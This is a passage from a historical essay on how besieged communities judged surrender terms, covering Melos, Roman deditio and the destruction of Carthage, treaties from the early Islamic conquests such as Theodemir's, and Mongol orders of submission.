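The Athenians built a wall around the city and took most of their army home. The Melians twice captured part of the siege lines, and once brought in food. Then reinforcements arrived from Athens, someone inside betrayed the city, and in the winter it surrendered unconditionally. The Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and later sent 500 colonists. Within two years "Melian hunger" was a joke in an Athenian comedy. Some Melians escaped, and Bosworth suggests that the commanders may have let a few go before the order to kill arrived.

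Diodotus had warned against exactly this kind of punishment for a late surrender.

### How much did Thucydides invent?

Thucydides was in exile in 416 and cannot have heard the talks. Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek critic of the first century BC, found it incredible that Athenian generals would speak so brutally, and the Victorian historian George Grote thought Thucydides had written the scene for dramatic effect. Bosworth thinks something like a dialogue took place, and that Thucydides got the gist from people who were there but made it more polished and balanced. That seems reasonable, though the speakers may not have used the famous phrases.

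Political realists, who explain relations between states by power and self-interest, often cite *The Melian Dialogue* as a statement of how the world works, but many classicists have read it as a portrait of arrogance. Thucydides turns next to the Athenian invasion of Sicily, in which Athens staked a great deal on hope and lost, so on that reading the Athenian envoys' warning against relying on hope applies to Athens as well.

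Bosworth disagrees with much of this. He follows Thomas Hobbes, who pointed out in 1629 that the generals probably had no authority to debate whether the attack was fair. They could discuss only whether Melos would fall with or without bloodshed, so their bluntness had a humane purpose. Bosworth thinks Thucydides blamed the Melians for refusing. The argument explains why the envoys spoke as they did, but it only partly defends them, because the danger they were warning the Melians about was the Athenians' own army. Bosworth calls the killings a crime against humanity.

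### What the destruction of Melos gained

Some historians have questioned whether Melos was neutral, because an inscription records Melian gifts to Sparta's war fund. The inscription's date is very uncertain, and Bosworth thinks it probably belongs to a much later period. The tribute list doesn't settle the matter either, since Athens assessed many states it did not control. Thucydides says the Melians were neutral until Athens plundered their land and openly hostile afterwards. In any case, Athens had tolerated Melian independence for the first fifteen years of the war, so it is hard to believe that the empire depended on subduing the island.

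The killings may have frightened some islanders for a while, though nobody can now tell. After Athens lost its fleet and army in Sicily in 413, revolts broke out across the empire. The rebels knew about Melos, but they revolted once they thought they could win, much as Diodotus would have expected.

In 405 the Spartans destroyed Athens's last fleet. Xenophon writes in *Hellenica* that nobody slept the night the news reached Athens, because they expected to suffer what they had done to the people of Melos, Scione and many other places. That fear made them hold out even as people starved. Sparta was at first willing to make peace if Athens pulled down about two kilometres of each of the Long Walls, which joined the city to its port. The Athenians jailed a man for recommending these terms. The politician Theramenes then offered to find out whether Sparta wanted the walls down so that it could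 enslave the city, or only as a guarantee of good faith. He stayed away for more than three months, waiting for hunger to make the Athenians agree to anything.

By then Sparta's terms were harsher. Athens had to pull down all of the Long Walls and the walls of the port, give up all but twelve ships, and follow Sparta in war. But the Athenians kept their lives and their city. Corinth and Thebes had wanted Athens destroyed, but the Spartans refused, saying they would not enslave a city that had done such service to Greece against the Persians. The Plataeans had appealed to their own service against the Persians when they pleaded before Spartan judges 22 years earlier.

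## Roman surrender and the rule of the ram

A community that surrendered to Rome usually had to do so before learning how it would be treated, whereas Theramenes could ask the Spartans what they planned to do with Athens before the city gave in. The Romans called this act of surrender *deditio* and used a set verbal formula for it.

Livy gives the formula in his story of Collatia, a town near Rome that surrendered to an early Roman king. The king asks the envoys whether their people sent them to surrender, and whether those people are their own masters. They answer yes to both. He then asks whether they hand over themselves, their people, city, fields, water, boundary stones, shrines and goods, and everything else that belongs to gods or men, into his power and that of the Roman people. They say yes, and he accepts. Zack (2016), in *Forschungen über die rechtlichen Grundlagen der römischen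 Außenbeziehungen während der Republik*, thinks the wording reflects Roman practice in the second or first century BC, long after the kings.

Polybius, in *The Third Punic War, 149-146 BCE*, adds rivers, harbours and tombs to the list, and says that people who surrender in this way remain "lords of nothing whatever". They had to accept without knowing *s* in the first section's inequality, the value of life under the terms, because Rome had not set any terms yet.

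### How far Rome was bound

Towns accepted this partly because it often turned out well. A bronze tablet from Alcántara in western Spain records one surrender from 104 BC, and Nörr (1989), in *Aspekte des römischen Völkerrechts*, describes it as the first surviving original document of a deditio. A people whose name survives only in part surrendered to the Roman governor, Lucius Caesius. He told them to hand over their captives and the horses they had taken. When they did, he declared them free and gave back the land, buildings and laws they had had the day before, for as long as the Roman people wished. Nörr discusses whether that last clause let Rome take everything back later or only left the settlement open until Rome approved it.

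Legal historians disagree about what Rome owed to people who surrendered. The Romans said they received them into their *fides*, or good faith, and some nineteenth-century scholars took this as a guarantee of life and freedom. Zack thinks it originally promised only an orderly procedure. On his reading, the surrender formula transferred authority over the community's possessions rather than the possessions themselves, so the community still existed and could send envoys and make further agreements. He attributes Rome's frequent leniency to military needs such as supplies, safe roads and the trust of people in the region. If he is right, a town's prospects depended on how useful it was to the Roman army.

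In 191 BC the Aetolians, a league in western Greece, learned how little Roman "faith" guaranteed. They had backed the Seleucid king Antiochus III against Rome, and after his defeat they decided to entrust themselves to Roman faith, thinking this would earn them a fuller pardon. The consul Glabrio asked their envoys whether they meant it, and they said yes. He then ordered them to hand over several allies, including a king. Phaeneas, the leading envoy, objected that this was neither just nor Greek. Glabrio said he could put them all in chains if he liked, and sent for a chain and iron collars. His officers talked him out of using them. When the news reached Aetolia, people were so angry that nobody would attend the assembly called to discuss the demands, so Glabrio lost the surrender and the war went on.

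The historian Erich Gruen doubted that the Aetolians could have been so ignorant, and thought Glabrio's temper and ambition explained more. Moreno Leoni, in *The Failure of the Aetolian Deditio as a Didactic Cultural Clash*, defends Polybius's account of the episode as a misunderstanding. He accepts that people who surrendered to Rome often expected mild treatment and often got it, and that the Romans encouraged this expectation, but none of this obliged Rome to be lenient. Phaeneas had some excuse for his mistake. A few years earlier, when the Aetolians were Rome's allies, the Roman general Flamininus had let them have a city that had refused to surrender, but not three others that had surrendered without hesitation. Anyone watching might have concluded that prompt surrender gave a city a claim on Rome.

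### Before the ram touches the wall

In 57 BC, Julius Caesar gave a clear promise to a town of the Aduatuci, a people in what is now Belgium. They had gathered in one stronghold with cliffs on every side except for a slope about 200 feet wide. When the Romans began building a siege tower some way off, the defenders jeered from the wall and asked how such small men would move it. They sent envoys when the tower started rolling towards them.

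The envoys offered everything except their weapons. They wanted to keep these because their neighbours hated them, and they would rather suffer any fate from the Romans than be tortured to death by those neighbours. In *Gallic War*, Caesar replied that he would spare them if they surrendered before the battering ram touched the wall, more because this was his custom than because they deserved it. They had to give up their arms, but he would order the neighbours to leave them alone, as he had done for the Nervii.

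The ram made a good deadline because both sides could see it coming, it moved slowly enough to leave time for an answer, and nobody could dispute whether it had reached the wall. Caesar also answered the strongest objection to disarming by offering protection against third parties, but he could not make that promise as visible as the ram. The Aduatuci threw down so many weapons that the heap nearly reached the top of the wall, but they hid about a third of what they had.

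That evening Caesar ordered his men out of the town and had the gates shut, so that no soldier could harm the inhabitants during the night. A few hours later the Aduatuci attacked his siege lines, using weapons they had hidden and shields made of bark and wicker. The Romans killed about 4,000 of them. The next day Caesar's men broke open the gates, and he sold everyone and everything inside. The buyers reported 53,000 people, according to the translation on Perseus.

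This is Caesar's account, and it gives him a good excuse for enslaving a town that had surrendered. If it is true, the assurance problem ran in both directions, since Caesar also needed to know that the people inside had really stopped fighting. The Aduatuci may have first hidden the weapons as protection against their neighbours or Caesar, though he says they had planned the attack beforehand.

Cicero wanted a more generous practice. In *On Duties* (*De Officiis*; Cicero, 1913), he argues that commanders should protect people who lay down their arms and throw themselves on a general's good faith, even if the ram has already struck their wall. That he had to argue for this suggests that not every general did it, but also that no unbreakable law forbade it.

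The rule seems best described as a custom, with the ram as a vivid marker of the last moment for an easy surrender. An article on HistoryNet calls it customary to spare enemies who yielded before the ram touched the wall, and cites Livy's remark that armies sack towns after capturing them, not after a surrender. Caesar claims less, since he speaks only of his own custom, and the formula of deditio does not mention a ram. Besiegers in early modern Europe drew a similar line at the breach in the wall, and argued over it in much more detail.

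### What came after the wall

Roman commanders had good reason to want an answer to a surrender offer before the siege began in earnest, because long sieges could kill besiegers too. Dobson's *Grim devastation* reports that at Numantia, a Spanish hill town that held out for years, cold and cramped quarters killed Roman soldiers in the winter of 153/152 BC. Dysentery and cold killed more in 141/140 and ended the operation.

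If a town fell to assault, the violence could be deliberate. Polybius describes how Scipio Africanus took New Carthage, the main Carthaginian base in Spain, in 209 BC. Once enough men were over the walls, Scipio sent most of them into the streets with orders to kill everyone they met and not to plunder until he gave the signal. Polybius calls this the Roman custom and thinks its purpose was terror. He says one could often see dogs cut in half in towns the Romans had taken.

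Mago, the Carthaginian commander, then asked for his life and surrendered the citadel. Scipio gave the signal to stop killing and start plundering, which was orderly too. No more than half the army ever collected booty while the rest stood guard, and officers sold the goods and shared out the money, including to the sick. The next day Scipio sent the surviving citizens home and promised about 2,000 craftsmen their freedom after the war if they worked hard for Rome.

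If Polybius is right, Scipio could stop his soldiers with a signal, unlike Henry V at Harfleur. That control makes the massacre worse, but it also makes a promise of safety more credible, since he could protect people who surrendered. His leniency afterwards won over the survivors, but it also showed the next town that some people could expect to go home even if their town was taken by force.

### Carthage gives way, 149 BC

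Carthage surrendered to Rome without a fight and still lost the city. It had been at peace with Rome since 201 BC and had no war fleet or elephants. Around 150 BC it fought Masinissa, king of neighbouring Numidia and an ally of Rome, and lost most of an army of 58,000. Rome began raising troops without saying why.

The Carthaginians condemned their own general, Hasdrubal, to death and asked Rome how they could atone. According to Appian's *The Punic Wars*, written some 300 years later, the Senate replied that they must make it right with the Roman people. When the Carthaginians asked what that meant, the Senate said they knew perfectly well. Utica, a port close to Carthage, then surrendered to Rome. This gave the Romans a landing place and meant that Carthage would get little credit for surrendering too. The Senate declared war and secretly ordered the consuls not to stop until they had razed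 Carthage.

Carthage sent envoys with full powers. According to Polybius, they found that the Roman army had already set out, so they surrendered unconditionally. The Senate congratulated them and granted Carthage its freedom, its laws, its territory and all its property. In return, Carthage had to send 300 sons of leading families as hostages within thirty days and obey whatever the consuls ordered. Back home, people noticed that the Senate's answer had not mentioned the city itself. A senator named Mago told them they should have asked about that before surrendering. He said they could now either obey, unless an order proved unbearable, or face an invasion.

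The Carthaginians sent the hostages, although Appian notes that Rome had given no security for their return. Polybius was on his way to join the Romans when he heard on Corfu that Carthage had handed the hostages over. He assumed the war was over and sailed home.

The consuls crossed to Utica, praised the Carthaginians for their promptness and asked why people who sincerely wanted peace should need weapons. The envoys answered that Hasdrubal, whom they had condemned to please Rome, was camped near Carthage with 20,000 men. The consul Censorinus said Rome would deal with him. The Carthaginians delivered armour for 200,000 men and 2,000 catapults in a long train of wagons.

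Then Censorinus told them to leave Carthage and settle anywhere at least 15 kilometres from the sea, because Rome was going to destroy the city. The envoys reminded him of the promise of autonomy. In Appian's account, he replied that Rome considered the people to be Carthage, "not the ground and buildings where you live". He also recommended farming as safer than trade. The envoys asked for time to send another embassy to Rome, and he refused.

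Each concession made it more dangerous for Carthage to refuse the next demand. Surrender took away its right to object, the hostages gave its leading families a private reason to obey, and the weapons it handed over were most of what it could have fought with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that freedom was worth 100 to the Carthaginians and defeat 0, and that their chance of holding out fell from 0.3 to 0.1 when they disarmed. The value of fighting then fell from 30 to 10. If they still saw a 0.9 chance that Rome would keep its word, they would have accepted any terms worth more than about 11. That would have included a new life inland, worth perhaps 20 to people who lived by the sea.

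But the order to leave also destroyed the trust. At 0.3, terms worth 20 are worth only 6, so even a one-in-ten chance was better. Nothing the Carthaginians had been trying to protect was left for obedience to save, and they had no reason to think that this demand would be the last. (A later section takes up the theory of rising demands.)

Appian describes a crowd tearing apart senators who had advised giving up the hostages and the arms. The same day, Carthage declared war, freed its slaves and begged Hasdrubal to forgive it. Men and women worked in shifts in the temples, making 100 shields, 300 swords and 1,000 catapult missiles a day, and the women cut off their hair to make catapult strings. The consuls delayed, partly because they thought they could take an unarmed city whenever they liked, and Rome did not capture Carthage until 146 BC.

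During the siege of Carthage, Hasdrubal, who by then commanded inside the city, asked the Roman commander, Scipio Aemilianus, to spare it. Scipio offered safety only to Hasdrubal, his family and ten other families, and would let him keep ten talents of his money. Hasdrubal refused to save only himself. Polybius found his speech noble until he considered that Hasdrubal held banquets while the town starved. When Carthage fell, Hasdrubal surrendered after all. Scipio's army destroyed the city and sold the survivors into slavery.

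Greeks argued over whether Rome had acted treacherously. According to Polybius, some admired Rome for removing a permanent danger. Others thought it was coming to crave domination as Athens and Sparta had, or said it had stooped to winning by deceit. Its defenders answered that Carthage had already given Rome the right to order anything, so no order could break a promise. That is a fair reading of deditio, and it means the Senate's promise of freedom should have reassured nobody. Yet Rome plainly wanted the Carthaginians to rely on that promise. If the Senate had announced its whole plan at the start, Carthage would still have had its 200,000 suits of armour.

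### Galba and the Lusitanians

About a year before the order to leave Carthage, a Roman governor in Spain used false terms to kill people outright. The Lusitanians of the western peninsula had been raiding Rome's subjects and had beaten several Roman armies. One governor captured their largest city, which frightened the neighbouring peoples into making terms, but they revolted as soon as he left for the winter. His successor, Servius Galba, lost about 7,000 men to them.

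When Lusitanian envoys came to renew the treaty they had broken, Galba responded sympathetically. In Appian's *The Spanish Wars*, he says that poor soil has driven them to robbery and offers them good land in three separate districts. The Lusitanians left their homes, and he sent them in three groups to wait on different plains. He told the first group to lay down their arms as friends, had a ditch dug around them, and sent in soldiers to kill them. He did the same to the other two groups before they could learn what had happened. The offer worked because the Lusitanians needed better land, and separating them kept each group from warning the next.

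Galba's enemies in Rome tried to prosecute him, but Appian says his wealth saved him. Nörr discusses the failed case as one of the Roman reactions to breaches of faith after a surrender. The people who had accepted Galba's terms had no way to enforce them, and Rome did not punish him for breaking them.

A few Lusitanians escaped, including a man named Viriathus. Some years later, about 10,000 survivors of Galba and of Lucullus, another Roman commander, were raiding southern Spain when the governor Vetilius trapped them in a place without food. Appian writes in *Wars in Spain* that they sent messengers with olive branches to ask for land, and that Vetilius was willing to give it. Galba had offered almost exactly the same bargain. Viriathus reminded them that the Romans had broken their promises, and said he could get them out. They made him their leader, broke through the Roman lines and later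 killed Vetilius in an ambush.

The fighting in Lusitania was already several years old when the massacre ruined an offer that might have ended it. In Appian's account, Viriathus later drew other Spanish peoples away from their allegiance to Rome. He fought until 139 BC, when a Roman commander bribed some of his friends to murder him in his sleep.

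## Treaty and force in the early Islamic conquests

When Galba broke his promises to the Lusitanians, they could respond only by fighting. In Damascus in the late eighth century AD, by contrast, Christians whose ancestors had surrendered to a Muslim army complained to a Muslim judge about their churches, showed him the surrender treaty, and won.

In the hundred years after Muhammad's death in 632, Muslim armies conquered the Persian empire, took Syria, Egypt and North Africa from the Byzantine (eastern Roman) empire, and overran most of Spain. Many towns surrendered on terms, and later generations argued about what those terms had been.

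### Three choices

Muslim jurists taught that a commander should offer unbelievers three choices, and a saying attributed to Muhammad lists them in order. The commander first invites the enemy to accept Islam. If they refuse, he asks them to pay the *jizya*, a poll tax, and live under Muslim protection. If they refuse that too, he fights them.

The first choice, conversion, is unusual because a town that accepted it would in principle join the conquerors, rather than labour for them as surrendering towns did in Deuteronomy 20. The second, paying tribute, rests on a verse of the Qur'an about people with earlier scriptures, and jurists disagreed about who else could be offered it. Al-Shafi'i, who died in 820, limited it to Jews, Christians and Zoroastrians, while many followers of Malik, an earlier jurist, extended it to idolaters.

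It is hard to know how often commanders made the offer in this form. *The Early Arabic Historical Tradition* (Noth and Conrad, 1994) classes the summons to Islam as a topos, a stock scene that Arabic historians reused from one battle to the next.

### What followed from treaty and from force

The jurists also sorted conquered places into two kinds. Some had come in by *ṣulḥ*, or treaty, which Carmona González, in *Una cuarta versión de la capitulación de Tudmīr*, describes as a contract in which both sides make concessions. Others had fallen by *ʿanwa*, or force. In outline, the law treated them like this:

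| | Treaty (ṣulḥ) | Force (ʿanwa) |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | Safe under the treaty | The ruler could execute captured fighting men, but not women or children |
| Captives | None, unless the treaty provided for them | The ruler could enslave, ransom or free them |
| Land | Usually stayed with its owners | Came under Muslim control |
| Taxes | Whatever the treaty fixed | Whatever the ruler set |
| Places of worship | Stayed in use, as the treaty promised | No guarantee |

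Jurists disagreed most about how to treat places taken by force. A minority opposed killing any captives. Al-Shafi'i wanted the ruler to divide captured land among the soldiers, like other booty, unless the soldiers gave up their shares. Malik held that the land became the common property of the Muslims, and Abu Hanifa let the ruler choose, so that he could leave the farmers in place and charge them a land tax. Reports about churches conflict even for a single caliph. Levy-Rubin (2011), in *Non-Muslims in the Early Islamic Empire*, cites some in which ʿUmar II (717–720) destroys churches in Muslim cities and others in which he forbids their destruction.

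Noth and Conrad argue that the theory tying a place's legal status to how it was conquered arose after the 630s. These rules would have given a town excellent reasons to surrender before an assault. Without them, defenders had to judge the particular offer they received and could not use a body of law to predict what would follow.

### The treaty with Theodemir, 713

One such offer survives from south-eastern Spain. In April 713 ʿAbd al-ʿAziz, the son of the Muslim governor, made a treaty with Theodemir, a lord who ruled the country around Orihuela and Murcia. König (2020), in *713*, translates the oldest surviving copy, which an eleventh-century geographer wrote into a description of the region. Its clauses run roughly in this order:

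- **The guarantee.** Theodemir has a treaty with God, and the protection of God and of Muhammad.
- **His office.** The conquerors will put nobody over him.
- **His people.** They will not kill or capture his followers, or part them from their wives and children.
- **Religion.** They will not burn churches or force anyone from their faith.
- **Territory.** The treaty covers seven towns: Orihuela, Mula, Lorca, Baltana, Alicante, Ello and Elche.
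- **Loyalty.** Theodemir must keep the treaty and pass on any news that reaches him. In the version that Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* prints, he must also refuse shelter to fugitives and enemies.
- **Tax.** Each free man pays one dinar (a gold coin), four measures of wheat, four of barley, four of vinegar, two of honey and one of oil. A slave's tax is half that.
- **Witnesses.** Eight Muslims attest the document.

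This treaty deals first with the ruler's own position, whereas the Rabshakeh at Jerusalem had promised Hezekiah nothing. Theodemir could surrender and remain lord of Orihuela. The tax clause also gave his subjects some protection, because anyone could tell if a collector demanded more than the four measures of barley it specified. A Roman deditio gave people no terms that were as easy to check.

Mérida, in western Spain, surrendered that June after a long resistance. According to an Arabic chronicle that König quotes, the Muslims took the property of those who died in one day's fighting and of those who fled, and their commander took the wealth and jewels of the churches. But the city surrendered by treaty, and the survivors kept their lives. Together, the two surrenders resemble the graded terms that Diodotus recommended to the Athenians.

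The same chronicle has a story about how Theodemir got such good terms. After losing most of his army, he stood the women of Orihuela on the wall with long sticks and their hair tied to look like beards. The Muslims took them for soldiers and negotiated. Once inside, they saw how few men he had, but they honored the agreement, much as the Israelites kept their oath to the Gibeonites. The story is probably a traveling legend, since the Lombards told something similar about their ancestors.

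A Latin chronicle finished about forty years after the treaty says that Theodemir visited the caliph in Damascus, who confirmed its terms, and that later governors did not change them. After Theodemir died in 744, a governor who needed money demanded 27,000 gold solidi from Theodemir's successor, Athanagild, who raised the sum within three days and returned to favour. The terms seem to have held for about thirty years but then to have protected Athanagild less well.

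Some researchers think someone later added these passages to the chronicle. The four surviving versions of the treaty differ on the towns, the produce and the witnesses. Luis Molina has doubted the text because Arabic writers disagree about who conquered the region and when, but he accepts that Theodemir surrendered by treaty. König finds Molina's objections reasonable but not decisive, because nobody can now reconstruct those two years of invasion without contradictions.

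### Damascus and Egypt

Damascus may have surrendered in 635, been taken by force, or both. In the account preferred by the ninth-century historian al-Baladhuri, the general Khalid ibn al-Walid entered by the eastern gate under a treaty with the bishop, while his colleague Abu ʿUbayda forced a gate on the western side. The two met in the middle of the city and agreed to treat all of it as surrendered. Other writers reverse the generals' roles.

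The story was convenient in a city where both Muslims and Christians claimed property. Some people said the Christians had agreed to give up half their houses and churches. Al-Waqidi, an earlier historian, replied that he had read Khalid's document and found no such agreement in it.

The largest of these disputes concerned the cathedral of St John, which the caliph al-Walid I had demolished to build his great mosque. When the Christians complained to ʿUmar II, al-Baladhuri says, he ordered his governor to give them back their part of the site. The city's Muslims were appalled at the thought of demolishing a mosque, so they offered to return the churches in the surrounding countryside, which the Muslims had taken by force, if the Christians gave up St John's. The Christians accepted, so their treaty helped them recover other churches even though it had not saved the cathedral.

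In Egypt the argument affected the taxes of a whole country. Shimizu, in *アラブのエジプト征服をめぐる論争について* ("On the dispute over the Arab conquest of Egypt"), explains that early Islamic law taxed treaty land and land taken by force in fundamentally different ways, so scholars argued at length about how Egypt had come under Muslim rule. In an anecdote supporting the treaty side, the caliph Muʿawiya tells an official to raise the tax on the Copts, the native Christians, and the official asks how he can when their treaty forbids any increase. In one supporting the other side, a local headman asks ʿAmr ibn al-ʿAs, the conqueror of Egypt, how much his people will owe. ʿAmr refuses to name a figure, saying that they are the Muslims' treasury and will pay more or less depending on what the Muslims need.

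People disagreed about whether a written treaty with Egypt existed. Levy-Rubin cites two reports from the Egyptian historian Ibn ʿAbd al-Hakam. One names three men who kept copies of ʿAmr's treaty. According to the other, ʿAmr kept all his agreements in a wooden box, and none of them was from Egypt.

John of Nikiu, an Egyptian bishop of the later seventh century, provides outside support for the treaty, at least for Alexandria. He describes the terms its patriarch made in November 641. The city would pay a fixed tribute, and the Muslims would keep out of its affairs for eleven months while the Byzantine troops left by sea with their belongings. The Muslims would take 150 soldiers and 50 civilians as hostages and leave the churches alone. But a Byzantine fleet recovered the city in 645 and ʿAmr had to retake it by force, so both parties had a factual basis for their claims.

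### Can historians trust the treaties?

Most of the Arabic histories date from the ninth and tenth centuries. By then, townspeople had good reason to remember a treaty with a low fixed tax, and treasury officials to remember a conquest by force or a treaty that named no figure. Robinson (2000), in *Conquest history and its uses*, shows these interests shaping accounts of the conquest of Edessa, in northern Mesopotamia.

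Abu Yusuf, chief judge to the caliph Harun al-Rashid, asked a learned man from the region how Edessa came under Muslim rule. The man was sure there had been a treaty but did not know what tax it set. He reported that local people had opposed a change in their taxes by arguing that the officials were "now ignorant, as we are now ignorant, of how things were at the beginning", and so should keep the existing practice. Yet later writers, in the ninth century, quoted treaties for Edessa at length. One treaty set a tribute of a dinar and two measures of wheat, and another required only that the people pay what they owed. Robinson concludes that knowledge of the conquest, unusually, grew over time.

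Albrecht Noth had similar doubts. He and Conrad argued that the earliest reports mentioned a treaty or an assault because that was how the town had fallen. Later writers, they argued, believed that taxes and property depended on how a town had fallen, so they made sure every town had a treaty or an assault on record. Levy-Rubin reports that Noth believed real documents lay behind many of the treaties, but that transmitters had altered some and added clauses, such as a ban on striking Muslims. Without originals to compare, he saw no certain way to tell the authentic text from the later changes.

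Other scholars have found the texts suspiciously elaborate, doubting that an army just out of the desert would have drawn up long contracts with witnesses and seals. Levy-Rubin answers that the people surrendering knew how to write such contracts even if the army did not. Like Robert Hoyland and several others, she reads the Arabic histories beside Greek, Syriac and Persian sources, and finds that towns in the region had been negotiating written surrenders for centuries. She thinks the Arabic word for a promise of safety, *amān*, also translates the Greek *pistis* and the Latin *fides*, the "good faith" that the Aetolians had misunderstood.

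This shows that such treaties were possible in the 630s, but a forger in 800 would also have known the standard form. Her better evidence is in clauses that soon became useless, such as an eleven-month truce at Alexandria, which nobody in the ninth century had anything to gain by inventing. At Marwarudh, in what is now Afghanistan, the local lord asked in 652 to keep lands that a Persian king had given his great-grandfather for killing a monstrous serpent, a detail that a later tax official would hardly have made up.

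Several historians had dismissed the treaty between Egypt's Muslim rulers and the Christian kingdom of Nubia as a legend or a forgery. In 1972, archaeologists at Qasr Ibrim found an original letter from 758 in which the governor of Egypt holds the Nubian king to an agreement very like it. The Nubians owed a yearly delivery of slaves, 360 in the version that later historians give, and the governor complains that they have been sending one-eyed and lame people, old men and young boys. The letter was written more than a century after the treaty, so it cannot prove the original wording, but it shows that people were relying on those terms long before the surviving histories quoted them.

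### Terms as claims

Whether rulers felt bound by a treaty matters more for assurance than whether it was genuine, and they often did feel bound. Robinson retells a report in which ʿUmar II asks whether Edessa has a treaty, and the bishop produces one. In another, the Christians of Damascus say that a Muslim notable has taken one of the fifteen churches listed in their treaty, and ʿUmar tells the man that if so, he has no claim to it. The judge in the later Damascus case read Khalid's treaty, checked that the Christians were paying the right tax, and ordered the Muslims to return the property or pay for it.

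The treaties' wording probably helped protect those who surrendered. Theodemir's treaty, like many others, offers the protection of God and Muhammad, so a Muslim who broke it wronged his own religion as well as his Christian subjects. Those subjects could make that argument to a Muslim judge, who already believed it. The people of al-Hira in Iraq had a more practical safeguard. They owed 190,000 dirhams (silver coins) a year for protection, and if the Muslims failed to defend them, they could stop paying until the Muslims did.

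Such a claim helped only while someone in power would listen to it. It also gave people a reason to forge evidence. One official recognised a supposed letter from Muhammad to the Jews of Khaybar as a forgery because it was dated 67 days before the town fell. A ruler who found a treaty inconvenient could also destroy it. The people of Takrit, north of Baghdad, kept their treaty until a governor tore it up, probably in the 790s. Robinson suspects that he did it for show, to tell them that he would now take what he liked.

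On some jurists' readings, a treaty could also stop applying as a town changed, without anyone breaking it. A widely accepted tradition banned new churches, and the sale of wine and pork, in cities that Muslims had founded, but required Muslims to keep their agreements everywhere else. Under al-Shafi'i's strict reading, a treaty town kept its rights however many Muslims moved in. Al-Shaybani, writing in the late eighth century, thought that once Muslims had made such a town into a city of their own, they should pull down its churches and let the Christians build new ones outside. A later commentator counted any place with public Muslim prayers and Islamic criminal punishments as a Muslim city.

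Levy-Rubin thinks the old treaties had become a nuisance by then, because they were too generous and too binding for jurists to cancel easily. Jurists therefore drafted a general treaty for all non-Muslims to replace them. The version that prevailed, known as the Pact of ʿUmar, is named after the caliph of the first conquests but probably dates from the eighth or ninth century. It forbids new churches and requires Christians to dress differently from Muslims. It is written as a letter in which the Christians themselves ask for these restrictions.

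## The Mongol conquests, 1219–1258

In the early summer of 1220 two Mongol generals, Jebe and Sübetei, stopped at Nishapur in north-eastern Iran while chasing the region's sultan, and demanded the city's submission. The city sent out food and presents. In return, according to Juvaini, Jebe gave its envoys a letter with a red seal and a copy of an order from Chinggis Khan, so the people of Nishapur, like the Christians of Damascus, had a document from their conquerors. The order offered mercy to anyone who submitted and death to anyone who did not, and in either case his wives, children and household would share his fate. The following April another Mongol army killed almost everyone in Nishapur and flattened the city so thoroughly that a farmer could have ploughed the site.

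Nishapur had rebelled in between, so the Mongols could say that they had kept to the order. In several other cities they could not.

### Orders of submission

The Mongols sent orders like this one to foreign rulers for decades. The order at Nishapur rested on a claim that God had given Chinggis the whole earth. The Lieber Institute's *Laws of Yesterday's Wars Symposium*, a post by Samuel White, explains that this claim made every foreign ruler already a subject in Mongol eyes, so one who refused to submit was a rebel. Mongol law forbade peace with anyone who had not submitted, which ruled out the neutrality that the Melians had asked Athens for. It also required commanders to declare war properly and to promise to spare a population that gave in. No full copy of these laws survives, so scholars have pieced them together from fragments.

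Juvaini praises Chinggis for avoiding the violent threats of earlier tyrants, but his own stories include such threats. At Zarnuq, Chinggis's envoy warned the townspeople that the plain would become a sea of blood. Juvaini says the Mongols warned only that if people did not submit, God alone knew what would happen. A letter from Chinggis's grandson Güyük to Pope Innocent IV ends in much the same way.

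### The first to submit

Rulers who joined Chinggis early got much more than their lives. The Uighurs, a Turkic people in what is now Xinjiang, owed allegiance to the Qara Khitai, an empire to their west. In about 1209 the Uighur king had his men trap the empire's overbearing agent in a house and pull the house down on him. The king then offered his allegiance to Chinggis, who told him to come in person. When he came, Chinggis let him keep his throne and promised him a daughter in marriage. In return, the king brought troops to one Mongol campaign after another.

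Arslan Khan, a ruler of the Qarluqs, another Turkic people, also killed his Qara Khitai agent, went to Chinggis's court and received a royal bride. Ozar, a horse thief who had made himself master of the town of Almaligh, did equally well. After enemies captured him while he was hunting and killed him, his son inherited his position and married a granddaughter of Chinggis.

These men were useful allies because they brought soldiers and knew the country. Chinggis also had good reason to trust the two who had killed their overlord's agent, because they could hardly return to that overlord. The arrangement with the Uighurs continued even after a later Uighur king confessed, in the early 1250s, to plotting against the Great Khan Möngke. The king's brother beheaded him on Möngke's orders and then received the throne.

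European reports from the next generation gave rulers much less hope. Gießauf's *A Programme of Terror and Cruelty* quotes the friar John of Plano Carpini, who wrote that the Mongols never spared nobles even when they spared others. That was an overstatement, since they had spared the Uighur kings. But a ruler who believed the friar would have had no reason to surrender for his own sake, even if his subjects stood to gain.

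### Central Asia, 1219–1220

In 1218 the governor of Otrar, a frontier town on the Syr Darya, killed the merchants of a caravan from Mongolia and took their goods. Juvaini says there were 450 merchants. Otrar belonged to Sultan Muhammad, the Khwarazm-Shah, whose empire covered much of Central Asia and Iran. Mahendrarajah (2023), in *Mongol Invasions of Khurasan*, thinks it is uncertain how much the sultan was to blame for the killings. But Muhammad then executed a Mongol ambassador and shaved the beards of two others, and Chinggis went to war.

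The governor of Otrar knew he could expect no mercy. After five months of siege, his colleague Qaracha suggested surrendering, but the governor refused. Qaracha slipped out by night with most of his troops, and the Mongol princes executed him, reasoning that a man who had betrayed one master would betray another. The governor held the citadel for another month and was throwing bricks by the end. Any other officer who heard about Qaracha would have learned that changing sides during a siege was dangerous.

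Civilians who surrendered early did better. After Zarnuq surrendered, the Mongols renamed it Qutlugh-Baligh, "Fortunate Town". The terms at Nur, the next town on the road to Bukhara, were unusually clear. Its people took some time to agree on them because they doubted that Chinggis had come in person and feared the sultan. Eventually they sent Chinggis a present of food, and he told them to hand the town over to Sübetei.

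Sübetei let the people of Nur keep whatever they needed to live and farm, including their sheep and cows. In exchange, they had to go out onto the plain and leave their houses as they were for his soldiers to loot. Both sides kept to these terms, and nobody was harmed. When Chinggis arrived, he asked how much tax Nur had paid the sultan. They told him 1,500 dinars, and he demanded that sum and nothing more. The women's earrings covered half of it. Nur had lost most of what its people could carry, but it still had its farmers and animals, so it could pay tax again the next year.

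Bukhara was much richer, and the soldiers in its citadel went on fighting after the citizens had opened the gates. Chinggis assembled 280 wealthy men and told them that he was God's punishment for their sins. He said they needed to declare only the property they had buried, not what they had above ground. He gave each group a guard to keep ordinary soldiers away while his officials collected the money. Much of the garrison came from the Qanqli, a Turkic people, and the Mongols killed every Qanqli male taller than the butt of a whip.

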